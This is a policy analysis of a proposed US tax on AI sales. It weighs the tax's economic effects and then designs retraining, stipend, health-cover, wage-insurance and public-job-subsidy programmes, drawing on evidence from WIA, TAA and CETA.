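The proposal to tax only sales to final consumers comes from research on a more extreme future, in which machines can do almost all valuable work. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood divide that future into two stages.

In the first stage, wages shrink as a share of income, but people still account for most consumption. The government can no longer rely on taxing wages, so it should move towards taxing consumption. Taxes on tokens, digital services and robot services would fit this stage if they applied only to final consumers. Diamond and Mirrlees's objection would apply to taxing the same services when businesses use them. Taxes on computing power or robots themselves would discourage investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly save them for later.

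A consumption tax also reaches wealth that people already own. With a 25% tax on purchases, someone with $100 can buy goods worth $80 before tax, whether the $100 came from wages or savings. Over time, the tax therefore has the same effect as taking 20% of wages and 20% of existing wealth.

In the second stage, AI systems use a growing share of resources for purposes that benefit no human consumer. A consumption tax would miss those resources, so the government would have to tax AI's capital directly. In the simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year. This result assumes that the AI system owns all the capital and that its spending does nothing for people. The 4% rate applies to AI's growing wealth, so it doesn't support a 4% tax on a developer's sales today.

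Korinek and Lockwood's advice for the first stage is a serious objection to Schatz's tax, which would presumably cover business customers. However, exempting them would leave out most of the uses that displace workers. The paper allows one exception, from earlier work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If helping workers through ordinary taxes and benefits is costly, a tax on technology that replaces them can encourage inventors to develop tools that assist workers instead. This stops working once labour has lost most of its value.

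Schatz's tax would be poorly suited to steering invention in this way because it would tax a system that helps a nurse see more patients at the same rate as one that replaces a clerk. A higher price for AI could therefore hurt the workers it assists.

### Does the tax code already favour machines?

The case for taxing AI is stronger if the tax system already encourages employers to choose machines over people. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that American labour faces an effective tax rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax law. More generous rules for deducting the cost of equipment account for about half of that fall.

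They calculate that the best tax rates would be about 18% for labour and 27% for capital. This result depends on two assumptions: that the supplies of workers and capital respond to taxes to a similar degree, and that problems in the labour market already keep employment too low, so taxing work does extra damage.

If Congress left those taxes alone, the recommended automation tax would be 10.15%. Employers would then automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10.15%. In the model, employment would rise by 1.14%. The tax targets tasks where machines are barely cheaper than people, because automating them displaces workers without adding much output. A general tax on capital would also discourage the use of machines in work where they are much better than people.

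An AI excise falls between the two. It would discourage replacements that save only a few per cent, but it would also make every other use of AI more expensive.

Casar bases the argument on payroll taxes, which employers owe on wages but not on AI. In the insurer example, the clerk's $69,000 cost would consist of a $64,100 wage and about $4,900 in employer payroll tax. Without that tax, the clerk would cost less than the $67,000 AI system. Taxing the system could then correct an existing bias toward AI. Casar's starting rate of 3% would add only about $2,000 to the system's cost, which is less than the payroll tax on the clerk.

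The Tax Foundation disagrees that there is a bias. Muresianu points out in *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel* that employers can deduct all their wage costs. Historically, they had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which made those deductions less valuable. The 2025 tax law let employers deduct short-lived equipment immediately, as they do wages, but most long-lived assets still receive less favourable treatment.

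Muresianu is right about the deductions, but they don't remove the difference in payroll taxes. An insurer can deduct both a clerk's wages and an AI subscription from its taxable profit, but it owes payroll tax only on the wages, and the clerk owes income tax on them. Borrowing to buy equipment can increase its tax advantage. Korinek and Lockwood note that a company that deducts the cost of equipment quickly and also deducts the interest can face a negative tax rate on the investment.

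One better objection to the size of the estimated bias is that payroll taxes help pay for workers' retirement benefits, so part of the charge may be closer to delayed pay than to a pure tax. The Tax Foundation also criticises Acemoglu and colleagues for ignoring what displaced workers do next. For example, a supermarket that installs self-checkout machines may move its cashiers to more useful work.

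The evidence suggests that the tax system somewhat favors machines over workers, but not that it favors AI in particular. Cutting payroll taxes or raising taxes on capital income would address this bias more directly than an AI tax. Leddy reports in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, considers such broad changes simpler and more durable than a targeted AI tax, with more potential to raise money.

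### Would the tax drive AI abroad?

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told Roll Call that if Congress taxed AI, "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". He wanted decisions about the technology to be made in America "rather than in China". He was making two claims, that companies would move and that American AI would advance more slowly.

The first worry is reasonable for the Warner and Wyden data centre plans, but a tax on sales to American customers would be the same wherever the company put its computers.

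Digital services taxes show that governments can collect from large foreign companies in this way. Langenmayr and Muddasani report that Britain's tax raised £713 million in 2022. About 90% of the revenue came from five companies.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) tests a related objection from Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, that a domestic tax makes untaxed foreign models more attractive. In the simulation, a tax on robots is hard to avoid because they are physical, but AI income can leave the country as a licence fee. The amount that leaves depends on an assumption, not an estimate. A sales tax would be less exposed than a profits tax because the government would charge it before the company subtracted the fee.

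A tax on sales would be hard to collect from some foreign sellers. It would also move part of the competitive disadvantage from American AI developers to American businesses that use AI. A software firm in Texas would pay more for AI than a rival in Germany, even if both bought from the same developer. Muresianu cites Federal Reserve research that links Europe's slower growth since 2000 partly to lower investment in new technology.

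The second claim, that the tax would slow American AI development, is harder to dismiss completely, because developers would have less money for research if they absorbed any of the tax. But a tax of a few per cent would be small compared with the industry's spending. Lautz and colleagues cite a Goldman Sachs forecast that a few large American technology companies would invest $581 billion in 2026. The highest revenue estimate under the illustrative schedule, $11.7 billion a year after revenues double, is about 2% of that, and customers would probably bear most of the tax.

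Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a levy of about 3% on model revenue, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*. He would be unlikely to propose that if he expected it to cripple his business. Michel argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that a tax near 100% would shift development offshore, which is plausible but is little evidence of what a 4% tax would do.

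The Tax Foundation's own estimate for Warner's bill also suggests modest economic damage. Lautz and colleagues calculate that ending immediate deductions for AI data centres would shrink the economy by less than 0.05% in the long run. Their central estimate is that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, within a range of $17.5 billion to $46.6 billion. That central estimate falls to $18.2 billion after they account for the income and payroll taxes lost in a slightly smaller economy.

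The bill would raise about $26 billion of the $29.9 billion in its first four years, then start to lose money in 2034. Companies would get the same deductions, only later, so the government would mainly collect the same tax sooner. The estimate depends heavily on the bill's definitions. The central case assumes half of data centres would use at least 20% of their capacity for AI, and 10% of those otherwise covered would escape by meeting an environmental standard.

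Warner's bill could therefore pay for a short programme but not a permanent one. An excise would not have that problem, because companies would owe it every year on new sales.

### Raising money or slowing replacement

Gordon and Patel, writing for the Tax Policy Center, argue that an AI tax would do "far less than its supporters hope." They see a conflict between its two possible aims, reducing AI use and raising money, because the more customers cut their use of AI, the less there is to tax.

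The severity of that conflict depends on how much customers cut their use when prices rise. Suppose AI companies sell $100 billion of services and pass on a 4% tax in full. If customers cut their use by 1%, the tax would raise about $4.1 billion and barely slow automation. If they cut it by 30%, the tax would raise about $2.9 billion and slow automation a great deal. The OpenRouter study points towards the first case.

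Falling AI prices also suggest that the tax would do little to slow automation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compares the $60 OpenAI charged per million tokens in June 2020 with the 10 cents charged by early 2026 for a model of similar or better quality. At that average pace, two weeks of falling prices would cancel a 4.2% price increase from the tax. A business that always buys the newest model may see much smaller savings, but few employers would keep a whole department because replacing it with AI cost 4% more.

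Gordon and Patel also complain that an AI tax would distract Congress from the national debt. They cite a study by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI improves the federal budget in every scenario. Even in the best scenario, the debt would reach about 126% of the economy by 2056, compared with 101% today. Gordon and Patel would rather tax income from capital more heavily, for example by raising rates on corporate profits and capital gains.

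In some countries, automation could increase the deficit even if it speeds up growth. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models European countries, which tax labour more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the deficit grows by nearly 1% of output because more income goes to capital and spending on public services keeps up with demand. If governments held those services at their current level, the deficit would shrink.

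Schatz's tax is meant to fund one set of programmes, so the debt is a weak objection to it, though a good reason to reform capital taxes. A few billion dollars a year would barely reduce the debt but could pay for a substantial amount of training. Broader capital taxes could fund the same programmes with less distortion, if Congress were willing to pass them.

**Schatz's design is much better suited to raising money than to slowing the replacement of workers.** The tax would grow with AI sales and bring in money before most developers had large taxable profits. It would protect jobs only where AI was barely cheaper than a worker, and the progressive rates would weaken even that effect. An insurer facing a higher price from a large developer could still replace its clerks by switching to a smaller developer that owed no tax.

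## Designing retraining with a stipend and health cover

To use the tax money for retraining with a stipend and health benefits, the drafters would have to decide who could join, what they would study and for how long, how much they would receive, and who would run the programme. In American programmes, giving people money for courses has often done little for their earnings, while advice from staff and courses designed for a particular industry have done better.

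### What earlier programmes achieved

The largest randomised trial tested services under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA), the 1998 law that governed the main federal training programmes until Congress replaced it in 2014. According to Mathematica, the research firm that led the evaluation, more than 34,000 job seekers joined at over 200 job centres in 28 randomly chosen areas between November 2011 and April 2013.

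The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three levels of service. The fullest included one-to-one help from staff and money for training. The middle level left out the training money, and the lowest offered only basic services, such as a resource room for job hunting.

The U.S. Department of Labor reports that over the next 30 months, people with access to training money did not earn significantly more than people with staff help alone, and were no more likely to have a job. But this was a weak test of training itself, because 41% of those who could not get WIA money enrolled in a course anyway, compared with 50% of those who could. If training raised each extra trainee's earnings by $5,000, nine more trainees per 100 people would raise average earnings by only $450, which is hard to tell apart from chance.

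WIA paid for training for 31 of every 100 people in the full-service group, but only nine more people per 100 trained in that group than in the group without the funding. If each course cost $10,000, the government would spend $310,000 to get nine more people into training, or about $34,000 for each additional trainee.

Staff help was a much better investment. People who could get it earned about $7,100 more over 30 months than people with only basic services, according to surveys, or $3,300 more over 36 months, according to employment records. On average, they received 27 more minutes of one-to-one assistance, along with more workshops, skills assessments and help with expenses. The gain is surprisingly large for so little contact, and the two estimates are far apart. Under either estimate, though, the Department calculated a net financial benefit to taxpayers.

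Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) is closer to what Schatz plans, because it combined training with income support. Two evaluations of it reached different conclusions. In 2012, Schochet and colleagues at Mathematica matched participants with similar people who had claimed only ordinary unemployment benefits, and concluded that TAA had little effect on whether people were doing anything productive, such as working or studying.

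Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, instead compared groups of laid-off workers whose petitions for help the Labor Department had given to different investigators. Some investigators approved far more petitions than others, so two similar groups from the same industry could have different chances of getting help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. The study covered about 300,000 workers over 20 years.

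Workers who got the help gave up about $10,000 of income while they trained, but ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than similar workers who did not retrain. A third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. By the tenth year, the two groups had the same annual income.

The help averaged $10,000 a year for training and $15,000 a year for income support over two years, so the public cost of about $50,000 per worker roughly equalled the worker's gain. Hyman estimates an annual rate of return between 0% and 9.1%, and considers that a lower bound, partly because some approved workers never used the help.

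Timing probably explains much of the disagreement between the two evaluations. The matched study followed workers for four years after they lost their jobs in 2005 and 2006. Those who trained for two or three years would have started looking for work in or near the financial crisis, while matched workers who skipped training could have found jobs before it. That left only a year or two of post-training earnings to measure, and most of the benefit in Hyman's data would have come later.

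The matched study also depends on the assumption that the two groups differed only in ways the researchers could observe. A worker who signs up for two years of training may already expect trouble finding a job, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Hyman's method avoids that problem and is more convincing, but it measures the effect only on borderline cases that a stricter investigator would have refused.

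The best results come from training for particular industries. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews randomised trials of programmes that screen low-wage applicants, teach them job-specific and general workplace skills, and support them along the way. Participants' earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training, and the gains lasted. They came from getting people into better-paid industries and occupations.

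One of those trials, WorkAdvance, enrolled 2,564 people with four organisations from 2011 to 2013. *Long-Term Effects of a Sectorial Advancement Strategy* reports gains during the first three years for some of the organisations in some years, so the choice of provider matters a great deal. Schatz also could not expect the same percentages for everyone, because the trials selected people who had been earning little and seemed likely to succeed, whereas a claims clerk on $64,100 a year may have to start a new career on less.

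Solon and Gramm, writing for the conservative Hudson Institute, argue that past programmes did little for workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else. The results for WIA training money give this argument some support, but those for staff help and industry-specific courses do not.

### Who could join and what they would study

Existing rules avoid most of the difficulty of proving that AI took someone's job. WIA's programme for displaced workers accepted people who had been laid off and were unlikely to return to their old occupation. It also accepted self-employed people who were out of work because of general economic conditions, which might include a freelance translator who had lost their clients. New graduates could use a related programme open to any adult.

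Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a national board to support training for workers affected by AI and other new technology. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it would give priority to displaced workers, recent graduates and people whose wages have fallen. Participants would get individual training accounts but pay part of the cost themselves. The Century Foundation would instead extend Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) to technology, with the Labor Department keeping a list of affected occupations and checking the details of each layoff. The list would need constant revision, and workers whose occupations were not yet on it would have to wait.

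The history of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) favours simpler eligibility rules. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) recounts that many of the workers TAA was meant for never got help. Schatz could open the retraining programme to anyone who meets the Workforce Investment Act's test for displaced workers or has spent six months looking for work.

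Open admission conflicts with the screening that the industry programmes use. One option is to give everyone an adviser and reserve the expensive courses for people who pass an entry test or a trial week. The adviser could direct the others to a preparatory course or a job search.

The bill could also improve the courses. Only 41% of people who used the full WIA services and trained for a specific occupation found work in it, and the Labor Department's evaluators concluded that the training did not always suit local employers' needs. The bill could fund only courses that employers helped design, and withhold part of the provider's fee until the trainee finds related work. Providers would then have a reason to turn away people who seem hard to place, so the final payment should be larger for trainees who have been out of work longer.

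The gains from longer courses may last longer, but the courses cost more and keep people out of paid work for more time. A typical WIA trainee finished in about five months, while TAA would pay for up to three years. In Hyman's study, the gains faded only in states where training was short. Most TAA courses led to vocational qualifications that take less time than a college degree, and Hyman suspects that the skills they taught went out of date.

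Some trainees would also have to move. In the areas with the highest unemployment, TAA made workers about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industry. A modest grant for moving costs would suit courses whose graduates can find jobs only in another city.

Existing job centres are the obvious choice to run the programme, but they would need more staff first. Many areas in the WIA trial ran out of training money, and budget cuts closed some centres. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that labour unions run both unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to help unions grow. Unions know their industries, but few office workers belong to one, so this would mean building a new system just when people needed it. It would be more practical to leave advice and payments to the job centres and pay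 specialist organisations, like those in WorkAdvance, to teach.

### What the stipend changes

About one in five trainees in the full-service WIA group left before finishing. Some left because they had found jobs, which is not a failure if the job is good. Others left because of illness, pregnancy, money problems or practical difficulties. Only about 20% of the group received help from the programme with expenses such as childcare, transport or tools. A stipend should keep more people in class, though it would not help those who fall ill.

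Many people in the WIA trial paid for a course without the programme's money, but far fewer can pay rent for a year without a wage. A stipend would therefore probably also bring in more people who would not otherwise have trained, which would make each place better value than the WIA figures suggest.

TAA's average income support of $15,000 a year is $1,250 a month, which is hard to live on in most of the country. A flat payment with an extra amount for each child would be fairer and easier to run than a stipend that replaces a share of the old wage. At 50% of the old wage, the clerk who had earned $64,100 would receive $32,050 a year, but a graduate who had never worked would receive nothing, and the highest earners would get the most help.

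The main danger of a generous stipend is that it makes taking a job less worthwhile. Suppose a trainee receives a $15,000 stipend and health cover worth $9,300. A full-time job paying $30,000 with no insurance would leave them only $5,700 better off before tax. Some trainees would sensibly turn it down and finish the course, but others might keep enrolling in new courses.

Hyman found no evidence that TAA's payments led people to delay looking for work, and attributes the lasting gains to the training rather than the income support. This offers some reassurance about a stipend of TAA's size, but less about one twice as large. Schatz could reduce the risk of delay by letting trainees who find a job early keep half of their remaining stipend. A trainee with six months left would keep $3,750, and the government would save the same amount.

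The stipend could also start only after state unemployment benefits run out, normally after up to 26 weeks. For a one-year course that began soon after a layoff, this would roughly halve the cost of the stipend. The rules would have to let people study while claiming these benefits, or they would have to wait half a year to start.

### How trainees would get health cover

Edwards (2026) argues that health insurance is the biggest obstacle to any long-term programme for unemployed people in the United States. People who leave a job can usually keep their employer's plan for a while under a federal rule called COBRA, but they have to pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own.

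In 2025 the average employer plan cost about $9,300 a year for one person and $27,000 for a family, according to the health research group KFF. COBRA adds a fee of up to 2%. A trainee using COBRA for individual coverage would pay about $790 a month, or 63% of a $1,250 stipend. Family coverage would cost almost $2,300 a month, far more than the stipend.

Congress tried to solve this problem for TAA workers with the Health Coverage Tax Credit, which it created in 2002 and let expire at the end of 2021. In its last years the credit paid 72.5% of the premium. Estimates from its early years put take-up well below a fifth of those eligible. People had to find a qualifying plan, deal with more than one agency and pay the rest of the premium. Some had to pay the full premium first and wait for the government to repay its share. At today's prices, the remaining 27.5% would be about $213 a month for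 a single person, or a sixth of the stipend.

In a new programme with 100,000 trainees, individual cover would cost $930 million a year if everyone took it up. At the same 15% take-up, it would cost about $140 million, but 85,000 trainees would get nothing from the benefit. Some would have insurance through a spouse. The rest might be the trainees most likely to quit a course for any job with a health plan.

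Schatz could avoid most of this by having the program pay the whole premium directly to the insurer and enroll every trainee who does not opt out. Paying for COBRA would let people keep their doctors, but it would not work for new graduates or for someone whose employer had closed and ended its plan. Those people could use the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges, which Brookings points to as a source of cover between jobs.

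Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, would be cheaper for the new fund, but eligibility depends on the state. In states that have not expanded Medicaid, a single adult whose only income is a $15,000 stipend could be ineligible for it but too poor for subsidised insurance on the exchange. The bill would need to cover that case explicitly.

### A budget for 100,000 and 1 million people

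The table combines Hyman's average costs for TAA with the 2025 premium for one person. It assumes that every trainee stays for a full year and takes the health cover.

| Annual cost | Per trainee | 100,000 trainees | 1 million trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | $10,000 | $1.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Stipend | $15,000 | $1.5 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Health cover, one adult | $9,300 | $0.9 billion | $9.3 billion |
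| Total | $34,300 | $3.4 billion | $34.3 billion |

The tax could fund the smaller programme. The illustrative rates would raise about $2 billion to $12 billion a year, enough for roughly 52,000 to 341,000 trainees if none of the money went to public jobs. A million trainees would cost nearly three times the highest revenue estimate.

These totals are probably too low, because Hyman's costs are several years old and the table leaves out advisers and administration. Giving everyone family insurance instead of individual cover would raise the cost to $52,000 per trainee, or $5.2 billion for 100,000 people. If courses lasted two years and 100,000 people started each year, the programme would have 200,000 trainees by its second year and cost $6.9 billion annually, even with individual cover.

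Existing programmes are much cheaper because most people who use them never receive training. Mathematica puts the cost of the two WIA programmes at about $1.8 billion for 7 million job seekers, or roughly $260 each. Even the 100,000-person version would cost almost twice as much as the two combined.

The evidence on staff help suggests spending some of the money on advisers. If an adviser's help cost $500 per person, $100 million would pay for helping 200,000 people, compared with fewer than 3,000 full training places. Schatz could offer advisers to everyone who qualified and still spend most of the budget on courses.

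Scale could also weaken the results. A programme with 100,000 trainees would be about 39 times as large as the WorkAdvance trial, and one with a million about 390 times. If a city has 500 openings for computer technicians, training 400 people may work well, but if it trains 4,000, they would be competing for the same 500 jobs. The trials do not measure how many trainees took jobs that someone else would have had.

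### Paying people to take a new job instead

Most of the money displaced workers lose comes from taking lower-paid jobs afterwards, according to the Chicago Fed's *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, and ordinary unemployment insurance does not cover those losses. Retraining does not directly address them either.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when someone takes a job that pays less than their last one. Hyman, Kovak and colleagues (2021) describe the version in TAA, which began as a pilot for older workers in 2002 and became permanent in 2009. Its standard terms covered half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, for people aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000.

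If the insurance clerk were 52 and moved from a $64,100 job to a $44,100 one, the subsidy would be $10,000 in the first year. That would use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for the second year.

A later paper by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, compared workers just above the age limit with workers just below it. The eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more afterwards, and the researchers estimated that the programme paid for itself through lower benefit payments and higher taxes. That is a better financial result than any of the training studies found for ordinary government-funded courses. The comparison may not hold for younger workers, who have more years left to benefit from a new skill.

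In *Wage insurance*, Robert Litan (2016) presented such insurance as a policy that both parties might accept. In 2026 he published a costed proposal aimed at AI, *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*. If the government insures workers against a loss of income instead of funding training places, it does not have to guess which skills employers will want. But it does have to decide how large a loss to cover and for how long, and a wave of layoffs could sharply raise the cost, whereas a training programme can cap its places.

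Kelly's bill would spend more on people while they were out of work. According to Roll Call, the bill's AI Horizon Fund would start with a $30 billion appropriation, which it would repay to the Treasury over time. The bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of former wages for 26 weeks, support small businesses and entrepreneurs, and pay for "service-to-career" places that lead into jobs that rely on human judgment, trust and physical presence. A council of AI experts, including people from labour and higher education, would oversee the fund.

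At $34,300 a place, $30 billion would pay for about 875,000 people to train for a year under Schatz's plan, but Kelly's money has to cover all these programmes. Start-up money would be useful in Schatz's plan too, because courses and advisers have to be in place before people need them, and the tax would take time to raise revenue.

The next table applies three approaches to the clerk, who had earned $64,100, and to a graduate who has never had a job. The unemployment figure assumes that the clerk stays out of work for all 26 weeks and that the benefit is uncapped.

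| Approach | Public cost for the clerk | Condition for payment | Help for the graduate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for a year | $34,300 | Enrolling in a course | Yes, if the rules admit new entrants |
| Wage insurance on TAA's terms | $10,000 | Taking a lower-paid job | None, because there is no earlier wage |
| Kelly's unemployment benefit | About $24,000 | Being out of work | Usually none, for lack of past earnings |

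Wage insurance looks like the best value for experienced workers who can find another job, and retraining looks like the best value for young people who can't find their first. Senator Mark Kelly would also help those young people through national service jobs. In a statement published by Kelly's office, Gene Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, praised these jobs as a way for entry-level workers to gain experience.

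Some plans combine retraining with wage insurance. Third Way, a centrist think tank, wants federal wage insurance for mid-career and older workers who may not regain their lost income through retraining. Marinescu's *Resilient by Design* proposes an "AI Adjustment Insurance" with longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. Schatz could add wage insurance to his plan fairly cheaply. Paying $10,000 each to 50,000 people would cost $500 million, about the same as 14,600 training places.

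### If AI takes the new jobs too

The hardest objection to retraining is that AI may soon be able to do the jobs people train for. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* notes that it is still unclear which industries workers should prepare to enter. In the WIA trial, for example, trainees with access to its funding were more likely than others to choose truck driving. A few years later, the White House Council of Economic Advisers expected 1.3 million truck drivers to face competition from self-driving vehicles by 2026.

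But those trainees may not have chosen badly. Someone who finished a five-month course in 2013 had about 13 years before that date, ample time for the course to pay off. A threatened occupation can still be worth entering if the training is short.

Suppose a course raises a worker's pay by $6,000 a year. If a year-long place costs $34,300, the extra earnings would take 5.7 years to cover it. A five-month place at the same monthly rate would cost about $14,300, which the extra earnings would cover in 2.4 years. If AI replaced the occupation after three years, only the shorter course would have raised earnings by more than it cost.

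This is in tension with Hyman's finding that the benefits of short training fade. A reasonable compromise is to split long courses into stages of about six months, each with a qualification that employers accept. Trainees could start work after any stage and return later, and the programme could stop funding the later stages if demand fell. The job centres should also publish how many recent trainees for each occupation found related work, so that applicants could see a market weakening before they enrolled.

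Kelly's focus on work that needs human judgment or physical presence is a sensible guide, but some of those jobs, such as home care, pay poorly, and many new entrants could hold wages down. Robots may also take over some physical work.

None of these precautions would help much if AI left too few jobs of any kind. Marinescu argues that insurance and retraining make sense when unemployment rises temporarily, but that a guaranteed income becomes the priority when joblessness is large and lasting. Schatz's programme is designed for a temporary rise. A bill could also allow for lasting joblessness by letting officials move money from courses to direct payments if, for example, fewer than half of trainees nationwide found any work within a year of finishing.

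## Paying governments to hire displaced workers

Training does little for people if nobody will hire them afterwards. In an op-ed published by his office, Rep. Greg Casar compared funding only training during mass unemployment to "offering swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". Schatz's first bill would also subsidise state and local governments that employ displaced workers, and require federal agencies to retrain people for jobs at those agencies.

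The outline in Axios does not specify the terms of the subsidy. They matter because federal money can easily go to jobs that would have existed anyway.

### How a hiring subsidy works

Suppose Congress gives a city enough money for 100 jobs at $60,000 each. Each $60,000 would cover a wage of about $47,000, the employer's payroll tax and health insurance for one adult. If the city would have funded 40 of those jobs itself, the subsidy creates only 60 new jobs and frees $2.4 million for the city to use elsewhere, which economists call fiscal substitution. Congress then pays $6 million for 60 new jobs, or $100,000 each.

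If every post had to go to a displaced worker, the subsidy would still help 100 of them. But 40 other applicants would miss out on jobs the city would otherwise have given them.

A ban that only covers replacing existing staff would miss a common form of substitution, in which a city uses federal money to fill vacancies it had already budgeted for. The *Federal Jobs Guarantee Development Act of 2026*, from Senator Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, would pay for job guarantees in up to 15 areas with high unemployment. It covers both cases by forbidding local governments from using the money to replace current employees or people "who would otherwise perform similar employment". The Labor Department's inspector general would audit the grants every year, and the department would recover money that a local government had misused intentionally or recklessly.

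Auditors would still have to work out what the city would have done without the grant. The Labor Department had a similar duty in the 1970s and lacked the time and staff to do this. A simpler rule would compare the number of jobs the city funds itself before and after the grant. A city that paid for 1,000 jobs would have to keep paying for 1,000 and add the 100 subsidised ones. The rule would need an exception for cities with falling tax revenue. A city about to lay off 100 people could not meet it, even though the subsidy would save those jobs.

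The share of the cost that the federal government pays also affects which jobs a city proposes. If the subsidy covered 75% of a $60,000 job, a new job would cost the city $15,000, while subsidizing a job it had already planned would save it $45,000. A city short of money might then propose only jobs it had already planned. Paying the full cost would avoid that problem, but the city would have less reason to make sure the work was useful.

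The subsidy could also shrink over time. Conversable Economist (2018), an economics blog, describes a proposal that would move people from a subsidised job to a private employer after 18 months. The government would then cover half of the first $30,000 of their annual pay, up to $15,000 a year. A gradual reduction gives an employer time to find the rest of the money, but a city that doesn't expect a larger budget would still have to let the worker go.

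### Public service jobs in the 1970s

The largest American test of this approach since the Great Depression came under the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA) of 1973, which paid state and local governments to hire unemployed people. Enrolment peaked at 755,000 in April 1978 (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, *The Public Service Employment Program*, 1985), and the jobs ended in 1981. Spending was about $12 billion over the fiscal years 1975 to 1978, according to *Moving Participants From Public Service Employment Programs into Unsubsidized Jobs* (1979), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO. At $60,000 each, 755,000 jobs would now cost about $45 billion a year, nearly four times the highest revenue estimate for Schatz's tax under the illustrative rates.

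Researchers disagreed widely about how many of the jobs were new. The estimates in the table come from *Public Service Employment* (Cook, Adams and Rawlins, 1985), which also contains their history of the programme.

| Evidence | Share of federal posts or money that replaced local spending |
|---|---|
| National employment data to 1975, including CETA's predecessor (Johnson and Tomola) | 0% after three months, 58% after one year, 100% after 18 months |
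| Field study of about 40 state and local governments | 18% in July 1977, falling to 11% in December 1980 |
| Pay records from 30 large cities | 70% in fiscal 1977, 23% in 1978, 29% in 1979 |

The first estimate is the least reliable. When other researchers changed its assumptions, the one-year figure ranged from 0% to 80%. The estimate also left out many jobs that governments had passed to nonprofits, whose staff do not appear in government employment figures.

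The city figures are based on a finding that each federal dollar raised city pay by 30 cents in 1977, 77 cents in 1978 and 71 cents in 1979. The 1977 estimate is so imprecise that the true increase could have been zero.

For the field study, researchers based near each government interviewed officials and examined budgets. They counted a post as new if they judged that the government would otherwise have cut it. In December 1979 they concluded that 14% of posts replaced local spending and another 35% saved services from cuts. If governments would have kept half of that second group anyway, the replacement rate would have been about 32%.

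Governments in extreme financial difficulty used only 6% of the posts they kept to replace local spending, compared with 31% for those under moderate pressure. The rate for nonprofits was 7%. Many governments under moderate pressure could have raised taxes to keep the jobs, but federal money made this unnecessary. Schatz could reduce substitution by letting governments pass posts to nonprofits and by giving more money to places in serious financial trouble.

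The money that substitution frees can still be useful. The field researchers estimated that governments used about 40% of it to avoid tax increases, saved nearly a quarter, and spent a similar share on other things, mostly jobs they funded themselves. In the example of the city with 100 posts, a quarter of the $2.4 million would pay for ten more jobs, so the subsidy would create 70 jobs in total.

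Congress tried to prevent substitution by changing the rules. From 1976, most additional posts had to be in special projects lasting no more than a year. In 1978 Congress limited workers to 18 months in the programme, cut the average wage to $7,200 (roughly $36,000 today), and reserved the jobs for people from poorer households who had been out of work for months. Local officials complained that they could no longer hire people suited to the jobs they wanted done. Enrolment fell by 150,000 in less than a year, then by another 150,000 once the time limit took effect.

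Schatz's drafters face the same difficulty, because the more useful a job is to a city, the more likely it is that the city would have paid for it anyway. Their subsidy may also lead to more substitution than the field study found. CETA's money arrived suddenly and its rules changed often, so governments had trouble planning their budgets around it. A subsidy funded by a permanent tax would be easier to plan around, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that substitution might grow in a stable programme.

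CETA's benefits for workers after they left were modest. People who started in fiscal 1976 earned about $300 more a year over the next two years than they would have without the programme, a gain of about 6%. When the jobs ended, many workers were left unemployed. Slightly more than half of them were receiving public assistance, according to GAO's *Implementation of the Phaseout of CETA Public Service Jobs*. They had about $300 a month on average, less than half their former pay.

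### What newer programmes achieved

Congress returned to subsidised jobs in the 2009 stimulus law. The law created an emergency fund within Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), the main federal welfare programme for families with children. The fund reimbursed states for 80% of their additional spending on certain kinds of help, including subsidised jobs. By the time it expired in September 2010, 39 states and the District of Columbia had used about $1.3 billion of it to place roughly 260,000 people in subsidised jobs. Around half of them were young people in summer jobs.

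That is only $5,000 of federal money per placement, because most of the jobs were short and states paid part of the cost. The fund shows that states can set up a large programme quickly, but its average cost is a poor guide to what a full-time job for a former claims clerk would cost.

The evidence on how participants fared afterwards is encouraging but weak. In Florida, participants' earnings rose by about $4,000 between the year before the programme and the year after it, compared with about $1,500 for similar people who were eligible but did not get a place. Employers chose whom to hire, so participants may have had better prospects from the start.

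Randomised trials avoid that problem. MDRC, a nonprofit research organisation, used them to evaluate 13 subsidised employment programmes in two federal projects. One project offered temporary jobs to people returning from prison and to parents who lived apart from their children. MDRC's *New Perspectives on Creating Jobs* reports that project's results for the last year of a 30-month study, when nearly all the subsidised jobs had ended. People offered the programme earned about $700 more that year than the control group, and 64% of them worked, compared with 60% of the control group.

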